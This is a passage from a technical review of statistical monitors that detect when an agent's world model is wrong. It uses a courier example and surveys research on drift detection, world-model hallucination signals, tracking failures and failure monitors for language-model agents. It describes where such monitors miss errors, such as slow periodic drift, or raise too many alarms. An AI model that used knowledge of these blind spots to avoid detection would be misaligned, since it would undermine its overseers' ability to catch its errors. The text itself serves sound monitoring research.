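The owner may not need this much tolerance, because the exact test that bets on 0.8 already tends not to raise alarms over harmless errors. At a true rate of 0.88, its chance of ever raising an alarm at α = 1% is at most about 9%. With F = 30, the average loss from such alarms is less than 3, whereas testing for harm adds a loss of 110 if the true rate is 0.8. Harmless errors like this would have to be about 40 times as common as the harmful one for the tolerance to be worthwhile. The tolerance is more useful with the uniform mixture, which detects harmless errors too.

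### Alarm fatigue

The rules for α and γ treat F as constant, but a false alarm can also make people less likely to respond to the next one. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies finding that 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors in intensive care are false, and that nurses face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. A review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. According to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the US Food and Drug Administration linked 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms.

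The share of false alarms varies widely between studies. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. Results may differ partly because researchers define false alarms differently. An alarm can correctly report a drop in oxygen but require no action because the level returns to normal within seconds. It distracts a nurse as much as an alarm caused by a faulty sensor. Similarly, a correct alarm about a harmless model error still interrupts the courier.

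The threshold rules show how the same problem could arise with a world model. Suppose the owner only glances at a road map after each alarm, at a cost of 1, instead of pausing the courier. The best γ falls from 33,000 to about 1,100, and the delay falls from 235 jobs to about 158. But at one change per 10,000 jobs, this lower threshold produces about nine false alarms for every real one. If the owner becomes careless and ignores half of all alarms, and the monitor restarts after each, the average delay doubles to about 316 jobs. This is longer than the 235 jobs with the high threshold, assuming the owner would have taken those rarer alarms seriously.

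A common remedy is to grade alarms by severity. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* calls grading one of the most important ways to stop doctors from overriding warnings about dangerous drug combinations, although there is no consensus on how many grades to use. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital whose system graded them, but only 34% at the other. Other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap.

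Labelling an alarm "severe" doesn't help if the monitor triggers it too easily. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings that a large teaching hospital's system had classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Most overrides seem to have been justified, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The system looked for drug combinations over too long a period and ignored relevant facts about the patient. A single combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the warnings.

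For the courier, the cost of a response can determine how likely an error must be before that response is used. A response becomes worthwhile when the odds that the model is wrong reach KF/L. A glance at the map that costs 1 is therefore justified when the model is about 10% likely to be wrong, and a pause that costs 30 when it is about 77% likely to be wrong. The monitor could trigger the glance automatically and call the owner only for the pause. The model would be wrong in about three in four of those calls, provided that the assumed rate of change is right.

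## Outcomes that are hidden, late or chosen by the agent

The monitors described so far test predictions about actions the agent has taken, so the agent's choices determine which errors they can detect. A courier, for example, finds out how well a route works only by driving it, whereas a weather forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast.

### A wrong model whose predictions all come true

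Suppose the courier can reach its customers by road or through a new tunnel. Its model gives jobs by road a success probability of 0.9, which is correct, and jobs through the tunnel 0.8, when the true figure is 0.98. At the usual payoffs, a job by road is worth 0.3 on average under the model and one through the tunnel −0.4, so the courier always takes the road. About nine in ten of its jobs succeed, as predicted. Its forecasts are calibrated, its Brier score stays near the expected 0.09, and no bet against them makes money on average. Yet a job through the tunnel would earn 0.86 on average, so the courier forgoes 0.56 on every job.

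A monitor would soon detect the opposite error. If the model put the tunnel's success rate at 0.98 and the true rate were 0.8, the courier would start using the tunnel at once. A monitor using the best bet would raise an alarm at α = 1% after about 15 jobs, by which time the courier would have lost about 6.

The courier that avoids the tunnel is in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed in 1993. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines it by two conditions: the agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs match the true distribution of outcomes for every action the strategy takes. The agent's beliefs about all other actions can be anything.

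The courier could have this problem even with a correctly specified model. It could treat the tunnel's success rate as unknown, start with a low estimate and never make enough trips through the tunnel to get the feedback that would correct that estimate.

### When experimenting doesn't help

Some errors persist even though the agent keeps trying every action. To describe them, Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent's strategy is again optimal given its beliefs, but the beliefs only have to fit the outcomes as well as the model allows. For parameters θ, they measure the misfit by

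K(θ) is the sum, over all actions, of the KL divergence from an action's true outcomes to the model's prediction, weighted by how often the agent takes that action.

In equilibrium, the agent gives all its weight to the parameters with the lowest K. This extends Berk's result on the limits of Bayesian updating to agents whose actions generate their data. The best-fitting parameters depend on what the agent does, which depends on the parameters it believes in. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian learner maximises its immediate payoff and its behaviour settles down, the behaviour settles on such an equilibrium. If the model can represent the truth, the equilibrium is also self-confirming.

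In one of their examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, which gives average revenues of 68 and 20. The monopolist believes that average sales follow a line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true averages is 42 − 4 × price, which is outside these limits.

If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would be 40 − 3 × price. This line predicts sales correctly at the low price, but it predicts sales of 10 at the high price and therefore revenue of 100, so the monopolist would switch. If the monopolist always charged 10, every best-fitting line would predict revenue above 50 at the low price, so the monopolist would switch back. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and 10 in the other. The best-fitting line then predicts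 revenue of 66.7 at either price. The monopolist keeps trying both prices but still expects sales of 6.7 at the high price, more than three times the true average.

In another example, an instructor praises or criticises each student's first attempt at a task and then watches a second. The two attempts are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor's model leaves out regression to the mean: in it, the second attempt equals the first plus an effect of the feedback and some noise. If the instructor criticises below-average attempts and praises the rest, students improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises even some above-average attempts, and further experience with both kinds of feedback doesn't correct the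 belief.

An outside monitor could detect both errors. The lowest value of K is also the fastest long-run rate at which a monitor can gain log-wealth against the whole set of models. For the monopolist in equilibrium, this rate is about 0.52 per period if sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. With the best bets, an alarm at α = 1% would take about nine periods. For the courier that avoids the tunnel, K is zero, so a monitor that looks only at the outcomes of its jobs can't detect the error unless the courier acts differently.

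### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Many learning agents explore by Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. Before each action, the agent draws one model at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. It therefore keeps trying different actions as long as it is unsure which model is right. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes what happens when the agent has only two models, which recommend different actions and may both be wrong.

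They apply their results to a firm that learns about demand while setting prices. Suppose the firm's high-demand model predicts average sales of 12 minus the price, and its low-demand model predicts 8 minus the price. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second. The table compares the models' predictions with two possibilities for the true demand.

| Average sales | At price 4 | At price 6 |
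|---|---|---|
| High-demand model | 8 | 6 |
| Low-demand model | 4 | 2 |
| Truth A: 12.5 − 1.5 × price | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Truth B: 7.5 − 0.5 × price | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Under truth A, customers are more sensitive to price than either model assumes. At a price of 6, sales are closer to the low-demand model's prediction, so the firm moves towards a price of 4. At 4, sales are closer to the high-demand model's prediction, so it moves back. Dai and colleagues call this the self-defeating case and prove that the firm's beliefs never settle. With these numbers, the firm charges each price half the time in the long run. A price of 4 brings in 26 per period and a price of 6 brings in 21, so the firm makes an average of 2.5 less per period than if it always charged 4.

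Under truth B, sales at each price favour the model that recommends that price. The firm eventually settles on one price for good, and early chance variation in sales helps determine which one. If it settles on 4, it earns 22 per period when it could earn 27. In a third case, one model fits better at both prices, so the firm comes to believe that model, even though the price it recommends may be the worse of the two.

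Under truth B, the firm's predictions do not come true, although Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming. At a price of 4, the low-demand model predicts sales of 4 and the firm sells 5.5. The firm keeps this model because its only other model predicted 8, which is further from 5.5. If sales have a standard deviation of 1, a monitor with the best bet would need about four periods to reject the low-demand model at α = 1%. Thompson sampling lets the firm compare its two models, but the firm needs a monitor to find out that both are wrong.

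An agent is less likely to switch endlessly among all its models when it has many of them. Dai and colleagues associate such switching with a balance point. If the average evidence from each action is random and symmetric around zero, this point exists with probability 2^(1−m) for m models, or about one in 500 for ten models. With that many models, the agent usually eliminates some, although it may keep switching among the rest.

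### Choosing actions that reveal a change

An agent's choices can hide a change from it, but better choices can reveal the change. Suppose the courier works in ten districts and a bridge closes in one of them, so that its success rate there falls from 0.9 to 0.8. At γ = 10,000, a CUSUM for that district takes about 207 jobs there to detect the fall. If the courier chooses districts at random, only about one job in ten is in that district, so detection takes about 2,070 jobs in total, and if it never works there, the CUSUM never detects the fall.

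Statisticians call the problem of choosing what to observe controlled sensing. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides, 2023) assumes that the agent knows how outcomes are distributed before the change and has a finite list of possible changes. At each step, the procedure finds the change on the list that best explains the last w outcomes. The agent then takes the action whose outcome distribution would differ most from normal under that change, as measured by KL divergence. A CUSUM statistic accumulates evidence for the current best guess, and the procedure raises the alarm when the statistic reaches ln γ.

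At a few fixed times in each stretch of w steps, the agent instead picks an action at random. Without these random actions, an agent that suspects district 3 could end up working only there, where it cannot learn whether the bridge has closed in district 7 or district 8.

The average run length is at least γ however the agent chooses its actions, provided that each choice depends only on the past. Each bet is fair given the action taken, so the choice of action cannot make false alarms more frequent than the guarantee allows. The worst-case delay approaches

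ln γ / (KL divergence under the most revealing action),

and Veeravalli and colleagues prove that no procedure can do better to first order. As γ grows, w also has to grow, but more slowly than ln γ, and the share of random actions has to shrink to zero. The random actions then cost almost nothing in delay.

They simulated ten sensors and let the agent read one at a time. The change raised the average reading of two sensors by half a standard deviation and that of a third by a full one, so each reading of the third gave four times as much evidence as a reading of either of the other two. Their procedure detected the change faster on average than a greedy method that reads one sensor until the evidence from it falls to zero and then moves to the next. With a window of 20 and a large γ, their procedure was almost as fast as the greedy method is when the change happens while it is reading the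 third sensor.

An earlier method takes a random action with a fixed probability ε at every step. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) tested it on simulated networks in which the agent chose where to look. In a "bandit" problem, an agent sees only the outcome of the action it chose. The table shows the average delays.

| Places in the network | Change known in advance | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
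|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 158 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 196 | 616 |
| 25 | 31 | 253 | 764 |

A variant that estimated the change from all its observations, not only those from random actions, cut the adaptive delay to 98 in the smallest network and 191 in the largest. Veeravalli and colleagues point out that the fixed rate of random actions lengthens the delay by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε). They also point out that the upper and lower bounds proved by Gopalan and colleagues differ by a factor of more than 160.

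Both methods require every change on the list to be visible under at least one action. The theory of Veeravalli and colleagues also assumes that all actions cost the same, which can make probing look more useful than it is. In the example with ten districts, the courier loses money only where the bridge has closed, and the alarm takes about 207 jobs there, whether they are consecutive or spread out. Concentrating on that district therefore brings the alarm sooner but leaves the loss at about 83. A probe saves money only if it costs less than the failures that would provide the same evidence.

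*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) considers an agent that can choose between two kinds of observation, one of which is more informative but uses more resources. One example is a battery-powered device with a motion sensor and a video camera. The device uses the camera while its running sum of evidence is at or above zero and switches to the motion sensor when the sum falls below zero. It returns to the camera once the sum recovers or after a set number of motion readings. The designer can set any limit above zero on the share of time the camera runs before a change. However large γ is, the detection delay is still at most a constant longer than it would be with the camera always on. This works because both sensors can detect every change the device has to look for, whereas the courier learns nothing about the tunnel from its jobs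 by road.

### The price of evidence

Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, calculates how much an agent must lose on its task to find out whether its representation is adequate. The representation is a compressed record of the agent's history, and it is adequate if the agent could do no better with the full history. The agent has a finite list of environments it might be in. For each environment, it knows whether the representation is adequate, the distribution of observations after each action and the average loss from each action. It doesn't know which environment it is in and doesn't observe its losses.

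The price of evidence, C, is the smallest value of

sum over actions a of (loss from a) × (amount of a),

where the amounts must provide at least one unit of KL divergence against every environment in which the answer is different. To keep the error probability at or below δ in every environment, the agent must accept an expected loss of about C × ln(1/δ) when δ is small. Huang proves that no procedure can do much better and gives one that reaches this figure to first order if observations can distinguish every pair of environments.

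The representation affects the calculation only by determining the list of right answers, so the calculation also applies to the courier's tunnel. Suppose the tunnel's success rate is either 0.8, as the model predicts, or 0.98. If it is 0.8, each trip through the tunnel earns 0.7 less than a trip by road and provides 0.298 units of evidence against 0.98. The courier therefore loses 0.7/0.298, or about 2.3, per unit of evidence. At δ = 1%, it loses about 11 over roughly 15 trips to confirm that its model is right. If the rate is 0.98, the tunnel is the better route and the courier loses nothing by gathering the evidence. With 1,000 jobs ahead, the trial is worthwhile if the courier assigns the higher rate a probability above about 2%.

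The action with the lowest cost may not have the lowest cost per unit of evidence. Suppose the courier can pay 0.1 to ask a driver leaving the tunnel whether the trip went smoothly. Half the drivers say yes if the success rate is 0.8, and 60% do if it is 0.98. Each answer provides 0.02 units of evidence, at a cost of about 4.9 per unit. Determining which rate is correct would take about 225 questions and cost about 23, twice as much as finding out by driving through the tunnel.

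Huang's method has two limits. Certification is impossible if no action can distinguish two environments with different answers. The list of candidate environments must also contain the real one. If the tunnel is safe in the morning and dangerous at night, neither 0.8 nor 0.98 describes it, and the stated error probability no longer applies. The method is useful for choosing a probe, but an agent whose list may omit the real environment still needs a monitor that can reject the whole list.

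### When probing is too dangerous

The average loss from gathering evidence is a poor guide if a single failure can be ruinous. Suppose a failure in the tunnel would destroy the courier's van. If the true success rate is 0.98 rather than the model's 0.8, the courier needs about 30 trips to confirm it and has only about a 55% chance of completing them without a failure. If the model is right, the chance of completing even 15 trips is about 4%. Asking 225 drivers then looks like the better option.

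The agent may also misjudge the risk of a probe, because it normally estimates that risk with the model it is trying to test. If the model gave the tunnel a success rate of 0.98 when the true rate was 0.8, the agent would calculate a 74% chance that all 15 trips would succeed. The limit on dangerous probes should therefore come from outside the model, for example from a list of actions the owner has approved.

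Such a list limits what the agent can learn. The procedure of Veeravalli and colleagues picks its random actions from all available actions. If the owner removes the dangerous ones, the guarantee on false alarms still holds, but the agent may never detect a change that only those actions would reveal. In some cases, the owner can make a probe safer without losing much information. The courier could drive through the tunnel in an old van with no parcels, provided these trips fail about as often as real deliveries. If no such probe exists, the courier has to stay on the road and will never know whether the tunnel is better.

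### Outcomes that arrive late

Even when the agent takes the right action, it may have to wait for the result. If the courier hears about each job 50 jobs later, an alarm that would have come after 104 jobs comes after 154, and the loss rises from 42 to 62. A better test cannot remove this delay, because the results haven't arrived yet.

Delays do more harm when they differ between successes and failures. Suppose customers complain about failures at once but confirm successes only 100 jobs later. At first the monitor receives only failures. If it bets on a success rate of 0.8, each failure doubles its wealth, so seven failures raise it from 1 to 128. Seven failures take about 70 jobs if the model is correct, so the monitor would usually raise a false alarm before the first confirmation arrived. If customers instead confirm successes at once and complain late, wealth falls at first and the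 alarm comes later than it should.

The owner can avoid false alarms of this kind by counting the jobs in the order the courier did them. The monitor then waits for the result of job 1 before using that of job 2, and so on. This delays every alarm by the longest usual wait. If some results never arrive, the owner can set a deadline and include "no news by the deadline" among the outcomes the model has to predict.

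### Outcomes that never arrive

Many outcomes stay unknown unless somebody checks. If the owner checks a random tenth of the jobs and the monitor bets only on those, the false-alarm guarantee still holds. But detecting a success rate of 0.8 takes about 1,040 jobs instead of 104, and the courier loses more than 400 before the alarm.

The jobs whose outcomes are reported must be a random selection. Suppose customers report every failure but only half of the successes. If the courier's model is correct and 90% of jobs succeed, every 100 jobs lead to 10 reports of failure and 45 of success, so the reported success rate is 82%. A monitor that bets on a success rate of 80% would raise a false alarm after about 280 jobs on average.

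An agent's own choices can also bias the sample it learns from. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a buyer offers a price and learns what an item is worth only if the seller accepts. If sellers of better items ask for more, the items the buyer gets are worse than average. A buyer who sees no link between asking price and quality assumes they are typical and underestimates what a higher offer would bring.

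When checks are expensive, predictions can partly replace them. Suppose a program judges from a photograph whether each delivery succeeded and is wrong 5% of the time, for successes and failures alike. Over 1,000 jobs, 100 of which the owner checks at random, one can estimate the failure rate as

(share of unchecked jobs that the program marks as failures) + (average of the true result minus the program's verdict on checked jobs),

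where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. The second term corrects the program's errors on average, however bad the program is. If the true failure rate is 0.2, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.026, compared with 0.04 for the 100 checks alone. The program's verdicts are therefore worth about 130 extra checks. A program that guessed at random would raise the standard deviation to 0.066, so the owner would do better to ignore it.

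Prediction-powered risk monitoring, the 2026 method mentioned earlier, builds on this idea by combining many predicted answers with a few true ones to calculate a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. This bound remains valid however often the user checks it. The quality of the predictions affects how soon the alarm comes, but not the guarantee on false alarms.

An earlier paper, "Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels" (2024), uses no true answers during deployment. It adapts the risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas by replacing the model's true errors with estimates from a second model trained to predict them. This allows monitoring where nobody can check results, but only if the second model's estimates remain informative after the world changes.

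A monitor that uses only the share of jobs the photograph program marks as failures cannot distinguish a worse courier from a less accurate program. When the courier's success rate is 0.9, the program marks 14% of jobs as failures. That share rises to 23% if the success rate falls to 0.8. It also rises to 23% if the success rate stays at 0.9 but dark winter photographs cause the program to reject 15% of successful deliveries instead of 5%. The owner would eventually find out which had changed by checking a few jobs at random.

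Huang proves a general version of this limit. If the agent's record has the same distribution whether the answer is yes or no, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, every rule for deciding from that record is wrong half the time. Huang also calculates how much the agent should then pay for an outside check that reveals the answer. If a wrong verdict costs r per job in either direction and T jobs remain, a perfect check is worth up to

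(T × r/2) × (1 − V),

where V is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the record, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With 1,000 jobs left and 0.4 at stake on each, the check is worth up to 200 to an agent whose record contains no evidence, and up to 20 to one whose record gives V = 0.9.

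## How monitors perform on learned world models and language-model agents

The courier's world model gives each outcome a probability, so a monitor can bet against it. Many learned world models are neural networks that instead output a predicted image or a list of numbers. A monitor for these models needs a surprise signal, a number that measures the mismatch between prediction and reality. The simplest is the prediction error, usually the squared distance between the predicted next state and the observed one. Other monitors compare the state the network predicted before an observation with its estimate of that state afterwards.

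The network's output doesn't show how often large errors occur when the network is right, so most designers measure errors on normal runs and use them to set an alarm threshold. A threshold set this way lacks the limit on false alarms that Ville's inequality provides. A few recent methods do have a limit, but they test claims other than "the world model is right".

### Games whose rules change

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, tried to do without a tuned threshold. They used DreamerV2, a world model that learns from images. It summarises the history so far and uses the summary to imagine a compressed version of the next image. When the image arrives, the model makes a new estimate from the history and the image together. Their monitor raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

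KL(both, history only) ≤ KL(both, neither) − KL(both, image only).

Each term is the KL divergence from the estimate that uses both the history and the image to an estimate that uses less. If the last term is moved to the left, the inequality requires the divergences for history alone and for the image alone to add up to no more than the divergence for neither. In a familiar world, both sources are informative, so their divergences are small. After a change, the history misleads the model, and the divergence for history alone grows. The alarm threshold thus comes from the model itself, but no theorem limits how often a correct model will break the inequality.

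The team trained agents in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated control tasks, then altered the environments and ran 300 episodes in each. They compared the inequality with two methods that have tuned thresholds. RIQN uses five networks to predict each feature of the next observation and runs a CUSUM on each feature's error. PP-Mare compares, pixel by pixel, the images that DreamerV2 reconstructs before and after it uses the new observation. The table gives some of the average delays, in steps.

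| Change | KL inequality | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | under 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| Seaquest: gravity changes | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Cart and pole: slight noise | 24.1 | 61.3 | 3.7 |
| Four-legged robot: more damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

In unchanged environments, the KL inequality had a false-positive rate of at most 1%, while RIQN's averaged about 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks. RIQN's false-positive rate on the cart and pole was as high as 68%, so its quick alarms there are weak evidence that it detects changes well. The KL inequality also clearly failed in some cases. With more damping on the four-legged robot, for example, its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a normal one) was 0.51, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

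One experiment shows how hard it can be to define a false alarm. An agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had never seen the door from behind. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal on the far side, the monitor mostly flagged the view of the open door from behind, and its accuracy was 49%. Training the agent from both sides raised accuracy to 91%. The door itself had not changed, so a change detector should not have flagged it. But the model was wrong about the door, and an agent about to rely on that model has reason to be careful.

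### Sensors that drift

A sensor that slowly loses its calibration is harder to detect than a sudden change of rules. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added drift to the velocity readings of four simulated robots: a half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. A small neural network predicted each robot's next readings from its current readings and action. Each episode had 300 normal steps and up to 700 with drift. Under linear drift, the error added to the readings grew by ε at every step, where ε ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5.

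Hong tried three families of detectors on the squared prediction error, all with tuned thresholds. The detectors looked for a high smoothed average, a high variance, or errors above a high percentile of normal errors. As ε increased, the share of episodes with an alarm jumped from about 0% to about 100% within a narrow range. For the half-cheetah, the jump came at an ε between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the detector's settings. A larger network made smaller errors but did not change where the jump occurred, because the detector measured errors relative to their normal variation.

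Hong concludes that the world model absorbs slower drift as normal variation. But a slow drift also produces only a small offset in a short episode. A drift of 0.0003 per step adds up to only 0.21 by the end of the episode, while 0.004 per step adds up to 2.8. A longer episode might have revealed some of the drifts that the detectors missed.

The detectors also raised false alarms on the walker, in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. A CUSUM did so in more than 95%, which Hong attributes to errors whose normal level keeps changing. A CUSUM works only if its increments average less than zero while nothing is wrong, and this condition can fail for long stretches when a model's errors are uneven. Hong concludes that this rules out classical change detectors altogether, but setting the CUSUM's allowance and threshold from complete normal episodes might fix the problem instead.

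### Why periodic drift went unseen

In another test, the offset followed a sine wave with a period of 100 steps and an amplitude of ε. No detector caught it, even at ε = 0.5. According to Hong, positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no trace of the drift for any detector to find.

This explanation doesn't work for squared errors. Errors of +0.5 and −0.5 average zero, but their squares average 0.25. If a sine wave with amplitude 0.5 reached the prediction error in full, it could add up to 0.125 to the average squared error. The half-cheetah's normal error is 0.163, so an increase that large should be visible.

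More probably, most of the offset cancels out of the error, because it is in both the model's input and the reading the model has to predict. Suppose a robot moves at a speed of 2 and its sensor reads 0.5 too high. The model receives 2.5 and, since speed changes little from one step to the next, predicts about 2.5. The next reading is also about 2.5, so the offsets cancel within a single step, whether or not the drift later changes sign. Only the change in the offset between steps remains, at most 0.063ε for this sine wave. At ε = 0.5 that is about 0.03, or 0.001 when squared.

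The comparison with linear drift was also uneven. At ε = 0.01, the linear offset could grow to 7, while the sine wave never exceeded 0.01. Linear drift raised the power of the half-cheetah's error signal to about 200 times its normal level, and the sine wave had no visible effect. An offset of 7 probably takes the readings far outside the network's training data, so its predictions break down.

Testing the detectors on a constant offset of 0.5 would help to decide between the explanations, because a constant offset has no positive and negative halves to cancel. If the detectors missed it too, cancellation over the cycle could not be the reason. Until someone runs such a test, we know only that these detectors miss small, slow periodic offsets, and not whether they would miss large or fast ones.

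### Falling before the alarm

The one-legged hopper often fell before any detector reacted. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. More than 99% of the hopper's episodes ended in a fall at nearly all drift rates, and even with almost no drift, about half did. The walker had the same problem to a lesser degree, and the half-cheetah and the ant did not have it. At very high drift rates, the alarm came before the fall because the error became unmistakable within a few steps.

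Like the courier whose savings run out too soon, the hopper falls before there is enough evidence to detect the drift. Hong recommends an external monitor for fragile agents, but a monitor that receives the same drifting readings would need just as long to detect the problem. A second speed sensor would help more. If it stayed accurate, the two sensors would disagree by 0.5 after ten steps, when the hopper is typically still standing. The claim that no internal monitor could react in time also goes beyond the experiment, which tried only a few kinds of detector on one signal.

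### Warnings before the outcome arrives

If waiting for outcomes takes too long, the agent could try to judge a prediction before acting on it. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks. They call a predicted future a hallucination if it looks plausible but differs from what the environment would do. In one kind, the model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. In another, it predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. In a third, errors build up over a long prediction until the model predicts something impossible, such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play.

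These failures were concentrated in situations that were rare in the training data, especially near the edge of the region the agents had visited. Hansen and Wang tested three signals that need neither labels nor extra training:

- They turn the predicted state into an image, encode the image again, and measure how much the state has changed.
- The model refines each prediction over several small steps, and they measure how much its estimate of the final result moves between them.
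- They repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results disagree.

Fast-moving scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divide each one by the usual amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with prediction quality. Training on every task equally often, instead of in proportion to how much video it had, lowered all three signals and improved the predictions. This supports the view that missing data causes many of the failures.

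The signals can rank predictions by risk, but they come with no threshold for raising an alarm and no guarantee. Random repetitions can also disagree when the model is correct. For example, a correct model of a coin flip should predict heads in some repetitions and tails in others. Agreement on a wrong prediction is more dangerous. A courier that crossed a bridge thousands of times before it closed has plenty of data on it, so its repeated predictions can agree perfectly and still be wrong. No signal computed from the old model alone can show that the world has changed.

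Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, trained a separate network to check the predictions of a frozen world model. They added noise to real next states and trained the checker to estimate the direction back towards the originals, given the current state. For a new prediction, the checker estimates the correction needed to make it a plausible next state, and a large correction suggests a hallucination. The checker's AUROC was 0.80 in a simple environment with a wall and 0.69 in a maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a single bell curve fitted to valid states. The checker can also locate suspicious image patches, which it did better in the maze than in the wall environment.

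*MEND* needs no error labels for training, but it needs predictions known to be correct to set the scale of its scores. The test labeled a prediction wrong if its error was above the median, so half of all predictions counted as wrong. If only one prediction in a hundred were bad, an operator would get many more false alarms for each real one. The checker also ignores the action. If the courier turns left and its model predicts the street on the right, the checker may accept the prediction because that street is also reachable. Versions that took the action into account did no better in these tests. Because the checker learns from past transitions, it becomes outdated along with the world model when the environment changes.

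### A tracker that loses its target

A guarantee is easier to obtain if the monitor tests a measure of performance instead of a network's full predictions. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, did this for programs that follow an object through a video. Each frame gets a quality score M between 0 and 1, for example from the overlap between the tracker's box and the true one. The null hypothesis is that the expected score never falls below a tolerance m. After each frame, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

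1 + λ × (m − M),

where it chooses the stake λ before seeing the frame. Under the null hypothesis this is a fair bet, so Ville's inequality applies. With a tolerance of 0.55, a stake of 0.9 and a score of 0.2, each frame multiplies wealth by 1.315. Nine such frames in a row lift it from 1 to above 10, the alarm level for α = 10%.

One of the two betting rules sets the stake from recent scores and reduces it to zero while their average is above the tolerance. The monitor therefore loses little wealth while tracking is good, which avoids much of the detection delay that a plain test builds up before a change.

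The study tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four collections, repeating each video 50 times with added noise. The false alarm rate stayed below 10% throughout. The average delay was about 0.9 to 1.5 seconds on one collection and 3.4 to 5.9 seconds on another, whose objects moved more slowly.

These results use the true position of the object, which a deployed tracker doesn't have. A monitor can instead compute M from the tracker's own confidence, but then the guarantee covers only that confidence. In a video of a sheep, the tracker drifted off its target while one measure of its confidence stayed high, and the monitor using that measure never raised an alarm.

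### Will this run succeed?

Many monitors for language-model agents rely on a verifier, another model that scores each step of a run for how promising it looks. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn these scores into a sequential test. The null hypothesis is that the current run will end with a correct answer. After each step, the test uses the ratio

(probability of the scores so far in failing runs) / (probability of the scores so far in successful runs).

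If both probabilities were known exactly, the ratio would be an e-process, and an alarm level of 1/α would be enough. In practice, the method estimates the ratio from finished runs with known results. A simple classifier learns to predict success from the scores up to each step, and Bayes' rule converts its prediction into the ratio. For example, if 80% of the earlier runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 50% chance of success, the ratio is (0.5/0.5) × (0.8/0.2) = 4.

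Because the ratio is only an estimate, 1/α is no longer a safe alarm level. The method therefore takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest ratio each one reached, and sets the alarm level near the top of these values. The probability of flagging a run that would have succeeded is then at most α, with an allowance for an unlucky set of runs. With the paper's way of splitting the error probability, the method needs at least 49 successful runs to set the level for α = 10%, and 765 for α = 1%. With fewer, it never raises an alarm.

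Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents (two that use tools and one that reasons step by step) on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. Their method kept false alarms within the limit on all six sets. The table shows the results at α = 40% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
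| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated alarm level | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with an alarm level based on 1/α | 41% | 84% |

Stopping the flagged runs saves computing time but loses some correct answers. On the MATH problem set, the agent solved 57% of the problems when every run continued to the end. With the flagged runs stopped, it solved 49% and produced 84% as much text.

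Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, question whether E-valuator's added complexity is worthwhile. They compared it with a fixed threshold on the verifier's score, calibrated on labelled runs. The simple threshold often detected a similar share of failures and raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the steps in mathematical problems. A version of E-valuator that relies on the 1/α level exceeded its false-alarm limit for one model at α = 5% and 10%. The comparison of delays somewhat favours the simple threshold, because each monitor's average includes only the failures it caught, so a monitor that also catches failures with late symptoms will look slower.

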